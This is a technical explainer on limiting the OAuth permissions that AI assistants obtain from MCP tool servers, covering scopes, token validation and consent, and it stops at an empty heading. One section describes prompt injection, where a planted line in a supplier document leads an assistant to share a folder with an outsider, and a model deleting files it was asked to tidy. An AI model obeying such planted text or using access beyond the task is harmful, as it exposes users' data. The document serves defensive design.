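# Limiting the OAuth permissions of AI assistants that connect to tool servers

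## How an AI assistant gets permission to use a tool server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other software. A company that runs a file store, a mail service or a code repository can make it available to assistants through a tool server, which offers callable functions, or tools, and describes each by its name, purpose and expected inputs. One tool might search files and another delete them. The assistant application passes these descriptions to its language model. When the model produces a call to a tool, the application sends the call to the server and gives the model the result. MCP's main programming libraries get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, according to the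 Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

An assistant connected to a mailbox might be able to read messages, send them, delete them or change the forwarding rules. MCP uses OAuth to control which of these the assistant may do. OAuth is the framework behind the web pages where users approve one application's access to their account at another. It replaced the practice of giving an application the user's password so that it could sign in as the user. In *Evolution, not Revolution*, Parecki (2026) recalls that this practice raised the questions of how to revoke one application's access and whether to trust the application not to store the password. Under OAuth, the application instead receives a token that expires and can be limited to some of the actions the user could take.

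### From a refused request to a tool call

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows a routine request. A user asks a desktop assistant to fetch the third-quarter board deck from the company's file store. The file store has a remote tool server that the assistant has never connected to.

The assistant application is the client: it connects to the tool server and sends requests on the user's behalf. (Strictly, MCP's documentation calls the whole application a host, which runs one client for each server.) The client sends its first request with no credential at all, and the tool server refuses it with HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized". This is how the exchange normally begins, because the refusal contains what the client needs next:

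```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="<address of the metadata document>",
    scope="files:read"
```

A scope is a text label, such as `files:read`, that names a class of permitted operations. Whoever builds the server chooses the scopes and decides what each one covers.

The client finds a short document about the tool server at the address in the header. The document names the authorization server, the service that identifies the user, obtains consent and issues tokens. The company that provides the file store may run this service itself, or the file store may trust a separate one, such as the system through which employees sign in to everything else. Dissanayaka compares the authorization server to a passport office and the tool server to the bouncer who inspects the passport. The authorization server publishes a second document, which gives the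 client the addresses for signing in and for collecting tokens. The client can find all of this without anyone configuring it in advance.

Next the client identifies itself, preferably with a Client ID Metadata Document. The client's identifier is a web address where the authorization server looks up a description of the client, so the two need no earlier relationship. Dissanayaka warns that the document identifies the client without authenticating a particular running copy of it, and that the authorization server still has to decide whether to accept it.

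The client then opens the authorization server's sign-in page in the user's browser. Its request lists scopes chosen in a fixed order of preference, starting with those in the 401 response. A `resource` parameter identifies the tool server where the scopes will be used. The user signs in, sees the request, and approves or declines it. The password goes only to the authorization server, never to the client.

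If the user approves, the browser returns to the client with a short code, and the client exchanges the code for tokens. Two checks protect this step:

- Before opening the browser, the client generates a secret and sends only a hash of it. It reveals the secret when it redeems the code, so a thief who intercepts the code alone cannot use it. The technique has the name PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).
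- Where the response names the authorization server that issued the code, the client compares that name with the one it recorded at the start and stops if they differ.

The authorization server returns an access token, the credential the client sends with every request, and often a refresh token. The access token lasts 3,600 seconds in the sample response in *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, the Model Context Protocol's official tutorial. When it expires, the client can use a refresh token to get a new one from the authorization server without sending the user back to the browser. The set of scopes the client now holds is called its grant.

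The client repeats its request, this time with the token. In the format of the July 2026 revision, the head of such a request looks roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_file
```

The body repeats the tool's name and adds the arguments, here the location of the board deck. The tool server checks the token, runs the tool and returns the document.

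### What the token contains

The tutorial builds a small test server and prints one of its tokens in decoded form. The fields that matter for permissions are these:

| Field | Meaning | Value in the test token |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The authorization server that issued the token | A local test installation |
| `sub` | The user | An identifier |
| `azp` | The client | An identifier |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the server for which the token is valid | The local test server |
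| `scope` | The permitted operations | `mcp:tools` |
| `exp` | The time at which the token expires | 60 seconds after issue |

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026 requires every tool server to check a token's audience and reject tokens issued for anyone else. Without this check, a malicious tool server could take the token that a client had just sent it and replay it at another server that trusts the same authorization server.

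When a tool server needs another service, called an upstream service, to carry out a request, it must use a separate token and may not forward the client's. The scopes that the user approved therefore limit what the client can ask of the tool server, but they do not directly limit what the tool server can do with its own credential at the upstream service.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* recommends short-lived access tokens because anyone who steals one can send requests that look legitimate until it expires. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop applications, it also requires the authorization server to rotate refresh tokens, replacing each one after use.

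None of this limits what a client may do while its token is valid. The test token names a single server and lasts one minute, but its one scope, `mcp:tools`, gives access to every tool on that server. Only the scope field can let a client read data without also letting it delete data. When a valid token lacks the scope that a call needs, the server returns status 403 ("Forbidden"), and the client can ask the user for the additional scope (step-up authorization).

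### Why a broad grant is riskier with an assistant

A conventional backup program might have permission to read and delete files. Its developers wrote the code that determines when it deletes them, and a reviewer can read that code and find every place where this happens. If the program has more permissions than it needs, the extra ones mostly go unused unless the program has a bug or someone steals its token.

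The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how the application gathers the tools of all its connected servers into one registry, from which the model generates calls during a conversation. The model chooses these calls based on the text it is given, rather than following a fixed code path. A user who asks for a folder to be tidied may want files renamed, but the model may delete them instead. If the grant includes deletion, OAuth will not prevent this.

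The assistant's actions are also further removed from the user's consent. OAuth records that consent once, when the user approves the grant. Dissanayaka points out that the assistant may then act on its own, possibly hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. Refresh tokens lengthen the time between consent and action, since the grant can last longer than the task that prompted it.

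Another risk is prompt injection, which is text in material a model reads that makes it act against its user's wishes. The material can be an email, a web page, a comment in a code repository or, as Agentic AI Wiki's *MCP* notes, anything a connected server returns. For example, the folder with the board deck might also hold a supplier's document with a line telling the reader to share the whole folder with an outside address. A person would ignore or report that line, but a model may treat it as part of the task.

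If the client holds only `files:read` and the server checks scopes properly, the resulting call to a sharing tool fails with a 403 error. If the client holds a scope for everything, the call succeeds, because the token is genuine, has the right audience and carries sufficient scope, so the server has no reason to refuse it. The Agentic AI Foundation quotes a conference speaker who warned that in this situation the access control system "does not flag anything since the agent had the required permissions".

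Broad grants are a poor idea for ordinary software too, but they are much worse for AI assistants. An attacker who wants to misuse a conventional program's permissions generally has to find a flaw in the program or steal its token. If the program is an assistant, the attacker may only need to put a sentence where the model will read it.

A narrow scope limits what the model can do through one server. It doesn't stop the model from treating that sentence as true or from using other servers. An assistant with read-only access to files on one server may still be able to leak the board deck if it can send email through another.

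### When a server needs authorization

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A developer can publish a tool server that accepts requests from anyone, which may be sensible for a server that returns public weather forecasts. If a server supports authorization and clients reach it over HTTP, the MCP specification recommends but does not require that it follow the OAuth procedure.

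The official tutorial goes further. It strongly recommends authorization in any of five situations:

- The server reaches data that belongs to particular users, such as emails, documents or databases.
- Someone needs to audit who did what.
- The server gives access to APIs (programming interfaces) that require the user's consent.
- The server is for an enterprise with strict access controls.
- The operator wants to limit or track usage for each user.

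Almost any server that provides access to a mailbox, a document store or a company's code will meet at least the first condition. The second and fifth matter even when the data is harmless, because a server that cannot tell its users apart cannot attribute an action to a particular user or limit how much each user consumes.

A local tool server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with the client through standard input and output, the basic text channels between programs (called the STDIO transport in MCP). The specification advises such servers not to use the OAuth procedure and to take credentials from their environment instead, typically a key that the user has stored in a setting on the machine. The Model Context Protocol tutorial also allows credentials from third-party libraries inside the server. The client and server therefore don't use the scope challenges and consent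 pages described above. A local server can do whatever its key allows, and it is up to the service that issued the key to narrow those permissions.

### How the rules developed

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorization mechanism and focused on local servers, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk by a speaker named Hanson. The revision of 26 March 2025 added a framework based on OAuth 2.1 and made PKCE mandatory for all clients. In the main example of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* text of that date, the tool server is also the authorization server. Hanson criticised the design for giving one component two jobs, though the text did permit a separate authorization server. The revision of 18 June 2025 clearly separated the two roles. It classed tool servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens, and had them publish the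 document that points to an authorization server. It also required clients to send the `resource` parameter to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for that revision. The same revision required tool servers to check a token's audience and banned them from forwarding a client's token.

The March and June texts contain little about scopes beyond an error code for insufficient permissions. The revision of 25 November 2025 added what the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists as incremental scope consent, which lets servers name the necessary scopes in a refusal and gives clients a procedure for requesting more. The same revision recommended Client ID Metadata Documents, demoted the older method of dynamic registration from "should" to "may", and required clients to refuse any authorization server that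 does not advertise PKCE support. The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration, tied client credentials to the authorization server that issued them, and required clients to check the issuer's name whenever a response includes it. That check blocks an attack in which a malicious authorization server gets a client to send it a code from a legitimate one. The revision also covers how clients request refresh tokens and has them keep their earlier scopes when they request new ones. Dissanayaka calls the revision a decisive hardening, while Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, sees clarifications of long-established OAuth practice. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July 2026 fits Tabata's reading better, since it lists the issuer check and the credential rule as minor changes. Adoption may lag behind the text. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of sign-in software,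 describes the `resource` parameter and the audience check, both mandatory since June 2025, as still widely omitted.

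## Dividing a server's tools into scopes and checking them on every call

MCP defines how a client asks for a scope, but not which scopes a server should have. According to the notice for the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026), developers have no guidance on how to define or manage scopes for tools. A developer can do the job in five steps:

1. List every tool the server offers.
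2. For each tool, write down what it can read and what it can change, assuming the worst arguments a model might supply.
3. Group the operations that carry the same risk.
4. Name a scope for each group.
5. Choose a small, low-risk set of scopes for clients to start with.

Take an invented example, a document server with six tools. Steps 2 to 4 might produce this table:

| Tool | What it can read | What it can change | Scope |
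|---|---|---|---|
| `list_documents` | Titles and dates | Nothing | `docs:read` |
| `read_document` | The full text | Nothing | `docs:read` |
| `edit_document` | Nothing | The text, though the server keeps old versions | `docs:write` |
| `delete_document` | Nothing | Removes a document for good | `docs:delete` |
| `share_document` | Nothing | Who can open a document, including outsiders | `docs:share` |
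| `set_retention_policy` | Nothing | How long the server keeps everyone's documents | `docs:admin` |

Listing and reading share a scope because a client needs the list to find a document, and anyone who can read the documents will learn their titles anyway. The other four tools each get their own scope because they can do different kinds of damage. A user can undo a bad edit but not a deletion. Sharing leaves the text unchanged but can give a stranger access to it, which is often what an attacker wants. Setting the retention policy to one day would make the server delete almost everything it holds, even though the call looks like routine configuration.

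An assistant has to list and read documents to summarise them. The `docs:read` scope is enough for this and gives access to two of the server's six tools. The wildcard scope `docs:*` gives access to all six. The assistant doesn't need the other four for the summary, but a prompt injection could exploit them.

`docs:read` is therefore the natural starting set. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with only low-risk discovery and read operations, then adding scopes when a client first attempts a privileged operation. The server should list only this starting set in `scopes_supported`, since some clients request everything listed there. On a server that holds medical records, even reading is not low-risk, so the developer might create a separate scope that only allows listing titles.

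How finely to divide the tools is a judgement call, but one useful test is whether a user would ever want to allow one operation and refuse the other. Listing and reading usually don't need separate scopes, and each extra scope makes the consent page longer. Deletion warrants a separate scope from editing, because if `docs:write` covered both, an assistant asked to fix typos could delete the file.

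The way a server divides its functions into tools also affects how easily it can check scopes. GitHub (2026) merged the project-management tools of its MCP server into three, for listing, reading and writing, because their descriptions took up too much of the text that a model can consider at once. This halved the space they needed. A read-only scope still works because reading and writing remain separate. But if the document server merged `edit_document` and `delete_document`, it could no longer determine the scope from the tool's name and would have to inspect the arguments of each call. According to the working group's notice, GitHub already has this difficulty with some of its scopes.

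A developer who builds a tool server on an existing API may be able to get some of the scope requirements from that API. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, each response from GitHub's API lists the scopes the token has and the scopes the action checks for.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad credentials with three kinds of narrower ones by replaying the same requests under each. The requests came from models that had been exposed to an attack, and they went beyond what the task allowed. The broad credentials let 1,649 of the sampled requests through, while the narrower ones let through none. The design nearly guarantees this result, since a working check refuses everything outside its scope, and the paper calls its main comparison degenerate. The experimenters also supplied the correct permissions in advance. The result therefore shows that scopes can contain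 a model that has already made a bad decision, but not that developers will set the scopes well.

### What a thief gains from badly designed scopes

The Model Context Protocol's security guide illustrates poor scope design with a stolen token. An attacker gets the token from a log, from a program's memory or by intercepting it locally. The token carries `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` because the server published every scope it had and the client requested them all.

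Suppose instead that the thief gets the token of the assistant that summarises documents. If it carries only `docs:read`, the thief can list and read whatever the user can, until the token expires. That is a serious leak, but the thief cannot alter, delete or share anything through the server. The mistakes that the guide lists would each make the theft worse:

| Mistake | On the document server | What the thief gains |
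|---|---|---|
| Using a wildcard scope | The only scope on offer is `docs:*` | All six tools, plus any that the developer adds later |
| Publishing every scope | `scopes_supported` lists all five scopes, and the client requests them all | All six tools, even though the developer divided them well |
| Bundling unrelated rights | `docs:write` also covers sharing, to avoid a later prompt | The power to share documents with outsiders, from a token meant for fixing typos |
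| Naming every scope in each refusal | A client that lacks `docs:write` gets a refusal listing all five scopes | All six tools, once the user has approved the larger request |
| Changing a scope's meaning silently | The developer adds a bulk export tool under `docs:read` | Bulk export, from a token whose user agreed only to reading |

The last mistake is the hardest to notice because every existing grant becomes more powerful while the token and consent record stay the same. A new scope name, such as `docs:export`, avoids the problem because clients have to request it and users have to approve it.

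Bundling is common in established services. GitHub's `repo` scope gives full access to public and private repositories, so a client that requests it to read one private repository gets far more access than it needs. Bundles also tend to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request more scopes as they gain features but never drop any when they retire those features.

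Broad tokens are also harder to revoke. According to the security guide, revoking one disrupts every workflow that depends on it, and the user then has to approve the whole set of permissions again. An organisation that suspects a theft may therefore hesitate to revoke the token, which gives the thief more time to use it.

OAuth's partial remedy for token theft is DPoP, which ties a token to a cryptographic key that the client holds, so a copied token is useless without the key. But as *Compromise Is Not Consequence* points out, DPoP does not determine what a client is allowed to do. It also does not help against prompt injection, because the legitimate client sends the harmful request with its own key.

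### Writing the map by hand or deriving it from a schema

The server also needs a map from each tool to the scopes it requires. The obvious approach is to write the map by hand. Apollo GraphQL's *Authorization with Apollo MCP Server* describes a server configured this way. Its tools are based on GraphQL, a query language in which each request lists the fields to return. The developer can set scopes that every request needs and add requirements for particular tools, such as requiring both `user:write` and `admin` for `DeleteUser`.

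The server compares the names in this map with the tool names in incoming calls, but it never checks the map against the list of tools that exist. Apollo GraphQL warns that a misspelled or outdated entry protects nothing. The tool it was meant to protect then needs only the server-wide scopes, and if the developer has switched that requirement off, any valid token can call it. The same applies to new tools until someone adds them to the map. Apollo GraphQL advises developers to compare the map with the live tool list at every deployment.

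A hand-written map fails more safely if the server refuses every tool that has no entry. A misspelling then stops the tool from working, which somebody will soon report. Under Apollo's default, the same mistake leaves the tool with too little protection, which may go unnoticed for years.

WunderGraph's Cosmo Router, which passes GraphQL requests to the services that hold the data, instead derives most of the map from the schema, the formal description of an API's data and operations. Developers can mark individual fields in the schema with the scopes they require. When the router starts, it identifies the fields each tool's query uses and combines their requirements. In *Per-Tool OAuth Scopes for MCP, Derived from Your Schema*, Soormally recalls that the router's first MCP server gave every agent every tool, so a read-only analytics assistant had the same permissions as an administrator's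 agent. Soormally argues that a separate policy for agents would drift from the schema and give the security team another thing to audit. Soormally works for WunderGraph and is presenting its product, but Apollo GraphQL's warning about outdated entries supports the point.

Soormally's example has two fields. `topSecretFacts` requires `read:fact` or `read:all`. `employee` requires either `read:employee` and `read:private` together, or `read:all`. A tool that queries both fields has to satisfy one alternative for each, which gives four combinations:

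| For `topSecretFacts` | For `employee` | Scopes the token needs |
|---|---|---|
| `read:fact` | `read:employee`, `read:private` | `read:fact`, `read:employee`, `read:private` |
| `read:fact` | `read:all` | `read:fact`, `read:all` |
| `read:all` | `read:employee`, `read:private` | `read:all`, `read:employee`, `read:private` |
| `read:all` | `read:all` | `read:all` |

The two middle rows are redundant because `read:all` is sufficient by itself. The choice is between three narrow scopes and one broad one, and it isn't always obvious which grants less access.

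Soormally is right that a flat scope for each tool cannot express such a requirement, but a hand-written map doesn't have to be flat, and Apollo's also accepts alternative groups of scopes. The main advantage of a derived map is that it stays current when somebody changes the schema or a tool's query.

WunderGraph's *Scope Enforcement* describes requiring these derived scopes in addition to more general ones. A token might need `mcp:connect` for any request, also `mcp:tools:execute` for any tool call, and also either `read:fact` or `read:all` for a particular tool. The platform team sets the general requirements, and the schema's owners set those for the data.

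The router can derive scope requirements only from fields that someone has marked. If it lets a model write its own queries, it also has to work out the scopes when each query arrives. WunderGraph describes this check as best-effort. If the router cannot parse a query, it passes it to the GraphQL engine, which is expected to reject it. This is safe only if the engine cannot parse the query either.

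For six tools, a hand-written map that denies anything unlisted is probably enough. Deriving the map makes more sense for an organisation that already marks its schema and has dozens of tools that each touch many fields.

### What the server checks

Scopes have no effect unless the server checks the token, and many servers don't require one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identified 7,973 live remote servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. About 41% let anyone use their tools, 29% relied on fixed tokens or API keys, and only 30% used OAuth. Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer system, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

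Where a server does use OAuth, the access token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of fields like the one in the official tutorial. Bertocci, in *RFC 9068*, sets out a standard format for such tokens, and Duende Software's *Why a Standard JWT Access Token Matters* (2026) explains the fields that it requires. The server should run these checks in order:

| Check | What the server does | Response if it fails |
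|---|---|---|
| Signature | Uses the authorization server's published keys to detect forgery or alteration | 401 |
| Issuer (`iss`) | Compares the issuer exactly with the authorization servers it trusts | 401 |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Compares the expiry time with the current time | 401 |
| Audience (`aud`) | Looks for its own identifier | 401 |
| Scope (`scope`) | Compares the token's scopes with those that the tool requires | 403, marked `insufficient_scope`, with the scopes needed |
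| The user's own rights | Looks up whether this user may do this to this document | 403, with no request for more scopes |

OpenAI's *Authentication* guide tells developers to treat every incoming token as untrusted and run the checks on every call. That applies even if the server has already declared each tool's scopes to ChatGPT, because the declaration only helps the client prepare its request.

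A server that trusts several authorization servers should confirm that the issuer named in a token is the one that signed it. Otherwise, one authorization server could issue tokens in another's name. Apollo's server makes this check once the developer has configured a list of issuers. It also has a setting that turns off the audience check, and according to Apollo GraphQL's documentation it passes the client's token on to the upstream API. The MCP specification forbids both skipping the audience check and passing on the client's token.

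Identity providers write scopes differently. Okta and Microsoft Entra ID, for example, may use a field called `scp` instead of `scope`. Apollo's server can read both, while Cosmo Router accepts only a `scope` field with the names separated by spaces. A tool server should also read the scopes from the token rather than assume the client got everything it requested, since an authorization server may grant less.

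#### When one scope includes another

Some scopes include others. On GitHub, `repo` includes `public_repo`, and `admin:org` includes `write:org`, which includes `read:org`, according to *PAT Scope Filtering*, Glama's copy of GitHub's documentation. A server that accepts only exact matches will refuse clients whose broader scopes already give them sufficient permission.

Suppose the developer of the document server decides that `docs:write` includes `docs:read`. A client whose token lists only `docs:write` calls `read_document`, and the server refuses because it checks for the literal text `docs:read`. The client asks the user to approve both scopes. The authorization server again issues a token that lists only `docs:write`, because that scope includes the other. The document server refuses again, so the user's approval made no difference.

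The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification requires servers to account for scopes that include other scopes. The simplest method is to keep a list of which scopes each scope includes, add the included scopes to those in the token, and check that the resulting set contains every scope the tool requires.

The server should not infer the hierarchy from the scope names. In the example, `docs:admin` covers only the retention policy. A server that treated it as full access would let a client with that scope delete and share documents too.

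#### The user's own rights

A scope limits what the client may do for the user, but it gives the user no new rights. Suppose an employee may read a contract but not delete it, and approves `docs:delete` so that an assistant can clear out old drafts. If the assistant tries to delete the contract, its token has the required scope, but the server must still refuse. The scope cannot specify which documents it covers, so only a check of the user's rights will protect the contract. According to the security guide, it is a mistake to treat a token's scopes as sufficient without any authorization logic on the server.

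More scopes would not help here, so the server shouldn't request them. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* explains that Claude asks the user for permission again only if a 403 response is marked `insufficient_scope`, and treats any other 403 as final.

#### Why one check at the start is not enough

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when servers check authorization once and reuse the result for later calls. The researchers built a program that traces each tool's code from the incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way. Where the code was ambiguous, the program made test calls. Of 6,137 servers, 2,846 (46.4%) either had no check or reused the stored result of an earlier one.

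Reusing an authorization is dangerous when a server has more than one caller. After the first user signs in, the server records that it has authorization, and a second caller, who may be an attacker, can then use the tools without signing in or stealing a token.

The 46.4% figure probably overstates the practical danger, because a server that only one person can reach may reuse its owner's credential without harm. In a smaller check of 87 popular open-source MCP projects, the same team found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

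### Why a refusal has to be an HTTP error

A server can refuse a tool call by failing the HTTP request with status 401 or 403, or by returning status 200, which means success, with an error message in the tool's result. Under the MCP specification, only the HTTP error reliably leads to a request for permission.

The client handles HTTP errors itself but passes tool results to the model. Anthropic explains that a 401 makes Claude pause the call, let the user sign in and then retry. If the server instead returns "please sign in" as a tool result, Claude gives that text to the model and continues. The model may repeat the request to the user, but no sign-in button appears. A developer who sees this might request every scope at the start, which defeats the purpose of dividing them.

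The server has to check scopes before it runs the tool, because once the tool's code is running, the programming library will wrap whatever it returns in a successful response. Anthropic's sample server reads the incoming message, looks up the tool's name in a list of protected tools, and sends any refusal before the message reaches the library. The Model Context Protocol's documentation for MCP Apps describes the same method.

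A server that streams its response has to check scopes before it opens the stream, because it cannot change the status code afterwards. The working group's notice says that servers are moving towards opening the stream as soon as a call arrives. It also describes GitHub's solution, a separate layer in front of the library that parses each message a second time. The July 2026 format makes the early check easier by repeating the tool's name in a header. A server that relies on the header must check that it matches the message body, or a client could name a harmless tool in one and a dangerous tool in the other.

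ChatGPT is an exception. According to OpenAI's guide, it shows a sign-in prompt for an individual tool only if the server has declared that tool's authorization requirements and returns an error result with the field `_meta["mcp/www_authenticate"]`, which contains the information that would otherwise be in the HTTP header. A developer complained about the conflict with MCP's rules in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*. A server that supports both kinds of client may need to produce both kinds of refusal. When the client already has a token, the server can use the client identifier in it to choose which refusal to send.

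A server can also prevent calls that will fail by hiding the tools that a token's scopes don't cover. GitHub's server does this for one older type of token, whose scopes it reads at startup. For OAuth clients, it uses scope challenges instead. A client won't normally call a hidden tool, so it won't receive a challenge for the missing scope. Hiding tools therefore suits credentials that can't gain scopes during use. The server still needs to check each call, because a client could call a hidden tool by name.

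### Keeping one user's data from another

When two users hold tokens with identical scopes, such as `docs:read`, both tokens pass the same scope checks, so the server needs another way to keep the users' data separate.

The problem is most obvious when a task takes several calls. MCP no longer has sessions of its own, so a server that needs to remember something between calls creates a handle, such as a job number, and the client sends it back as an ordinary argument. Suppose the document server stores the first user's search results under the handle `job-1042`, and the second user guesses that number. The second user's token is genuine, current, meant for this server and has the right scope. If the server looks up the job by its number alone, it will return the first user's results.

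The security guide calls this state handle hijacking. It forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity and recommends storing the data under a combined key, `<user_id>:<handle>`. The user ID must come from the verified token, never from an argument, because a client can put anything in an argument. When the second user sends `job-1042`, the server looks for that user's own `job-1042` and finds nothing. Random handles that expire are harder to guess, but they don't replace this check, since a handle can also leak through a log or a shared conversation.

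The same rule applies to cached documents and stored credentials for upstream services. If the server uses one user's upstream credential for everyone, other users' requests will run with that user's access, no matter how narrow the scopes in their tokens are. A server that trusts several authorization servers should also include the issuer in the key, because two of them might assign the same identifier to different people.

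## What the assistant requests when it first connects

When a client connects to a tool server for the first time, it has to choose which scopes to request, often before it knows what the user will want done there. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026 recommends this order:

1. If the server's 401 response names scopes, request those.
2. If it names none, request every scope in `scopes_supported`, the list in the server's metadata document.
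3. If the server publishes no such list, leave the `scope` parameter out of the request.

Suppose an assistant connects to the document server from the previous section. The server refuses the first request:

```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
    resource_metadata="<address of the metadata document>",
    scope="docs:read"
```

The client fetches the metadata document:

```
{
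  "resource": "<address of the document server>",
  "authorization_servers": ["<address of the authorization server>"],
  "scopes_supported": ["docs:read"]
}
```

It then opens the authorization server's sign-in page with the following request (line breaks added, special characters left unencoded):

```
GET /authorize
    ?response_type=code
    &client_id=<address of the client's description>
    &redirect_uri=<address for returning to the client>
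    &code_challenge=<hash of the client's secret>
    &code_challenge_method=S256
    &state=<random value>
    &scope=docs:read
    &resource=<address of the document server>
```

The `scope` value comes from the challenge in the 401 response. If the metadata document had listed all five of the server's scopes, the client should still have requested only `docs:read`, because the specification makes the scopes in a challenge authoritative for the current operation. A challenge can also include a scope that the metadata document doesn't list.

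In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally tried the example client from MCP's TypeScript library. The server's first challenge listed only `employees:read`. The client connected with that one scope and used it to call a tool that reads employee records.

A server that refuses the first request has no information yet about what the user wants, so it can only list a general starting set of scopes. Anthropic describes an alternative in which clients can connect and list the tools without signing in, and the server sends a 401 only when the model calls a protected tool. That response can list exactly the scopes the tool needs. In Anthropic's sample shop, anyone can browse the products, but a call to `get_my_orders` produces a challenge for `orders:read`. The drawback is that strangers can read the list of tools, which some companies won't want.

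### How the `resource` parameter ties a token to one server

Different servers can use the same scope names. A company might have one document server for marketing and another for personnel files, both using `docs:read` and both trusting the same authorization server. The `resource` parameter identifies the intended document server by its address. The client has to send it both when it opens the sign-in page and when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server should then write the address into the token's audience field, so that the personnel server will reject a token the user approved for the marketing server.

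Under the specification, clients should use the most specific address they can. Where one host runs several tool servers, the address may need to include a path to tell them apart.

The client also has to confirm that the metadata document describes the server it contacted. *Resource server does not implement OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata*, a troubleshooting guide from the API gateway company Zuplo, explains that clients must discard a document whose `resource` value doesn't match. Developers can cause a mismatch by publishing an internal address instead of the one clients use. If the 401 response doesn't give the document's address, the discovery rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) have the client try two standard locations, first one that includes the server's path, then one at the root of the host.

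Many authorization servers ignore the `resource` parameter. Zuplo's *MCP identity provider support* lists seven products, checked in July 2026. Six don't support the parameter, including Microsoft Entra ID, Amazon Cognito and Keycloak. The seventh, Auth0, supports it partially, because Auth0's own `audience` parameter takes precedence if a request contains both.

Clients must send `resource` even if the authorization server ignores it. A server that ignores it may issue a token without the right audience, which a correctly built tool server will reject. The developer then has to get the audience into the token another way. In Keycloak, for instance, an administrator can attach an audience to a scope, so that requesting the scope adds the audience to the token. A developer may be tempted to switch off the audience check instead, but the tool server would then accept tokens meant for other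 servers.

### When the server names no scopes

Since its November 2025 revision, the MCP specification has recommended that servers name scopes in the 401 response (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Not all servers do. The sample responses in Probo's *MCP authentication* and OpusDNS's *OAuth details* both give the address of the metadata document but no scopes. A client that follows the specification will therefore request every scope the document lists. In Probo's shortened example, the list contains `openid`, `v1:iam` and `v1:risk`. The last two look like scopes for whole sections of the product, and the client would request both even if the user only wanted to look up one risk.

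This fallback can reasonably be defended because a general-purpose client has no information about the server's domain, so it cannot determine whether looking up a risk also requires `v1:iam`. If it requests too few scopes, the tool call fails. Requesting the whole list is simpler for the client and leaves the decision to the authorization server and the user.

The request stays small only if the list is short. The specification intends `scopes_supported` to hold the minimum for basic functionality, with clients requesting other scopes later. But the name suggests a complete inventory, and a developer who takes it that way will publish every scope the server has. The client has no means of telling a starting set from an inventory. With the document server, the possibilities are:

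| Scopes in the 401 response | `scopes_supported` | What the client requests | Tools it can use if the user agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs:read` | Any list, or none | `docs:read` | Two of six |
| None | `docs:read` | `docs:read` | Two of six |
| None | All five scopes | All five scopes | All six |
| None | No list | No `scope` parameter | Depends on the authorization server |

The client follows the specification in every row. In the third row, an assistant that only has to summarise a document requests permission to delete it, share it and change the retention policy.

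Publishing no list at all does not reliably avoid this, because when a request has no `scope` parameter, OAuth allows the authorization server to reject it or apply a default, which may be broad. Some clients also look for scopes elsewhere. Sumo Logic, a log analysis company, began publishing `scopes_supported` for its MCP server in August 2026. According to the company's *MCP Server Publishes Supported OAuth Scopes* (2026), a properly built client can now request just the scopes relevant to MCP "instead of every scope available in your org".

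The defence of the fallback also assumes that a client that knew more about the domain would request less. Databricks prepares connections to particular services in advance, so it can choose scopes that suit each one. Its documentation lists 12 scopes for Atlassian, which cover reading, searching and writing to both Jira issues and Confluence pages. Databricks knows the domain well but can't know each user's task in advance. The scopes are sensible for a connection that has to serve many users with different tasks, but someone who only wants to search Confluence doesn't need the write scopes.

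Cloudflare ran into the same difficulty. Agents request permission for everything they might do, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026). In response, Cloudflare lets users decline some of the scopes, including on the MCP server for its own API (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Requesting a refresh token

One common scope, `offline_access`, affects how long access lasts rather than which operations it covers. A client includes it to ask for a refresh token. The July 2026 specification allows a client to add `offline_access` if the authorization server's own metadata lists it. The authorization server decides whether to issue a refresh token, so the client can't count on getting one.

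The specification advises tool servers not to put `offline_access` in their challenges or in `scopes_supported`, since no tool needs a refresh token to run. If a server lists it, every client that uses the fallback will ask for lasting access, even if the client has no use for it. The metadata document of FlashAlpha's MCP server, for example, lists `offline_access` alongside `flashalpha.mcp` and three scopes for identifying the user.

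Whether a client should request a refresh token depends on the task. An assistant that summarises one document will probably finish before its first access token expires. Without a refresh token, one that checks a mailbox every morning would have to ask the user to sign in again each day. Zuplo's *ChatGPT connectors and apps* warns that ChatGPT can lose access when the original authorization expires if OAuth was set up without `offline_access`. It isn't clear at first connection whether the user will come back the next day, so chat applications have a reason to request a refresh token every time. A user who wanted a single summary may therefore create a grant that works for months.

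### What Claude and ChatGPT request

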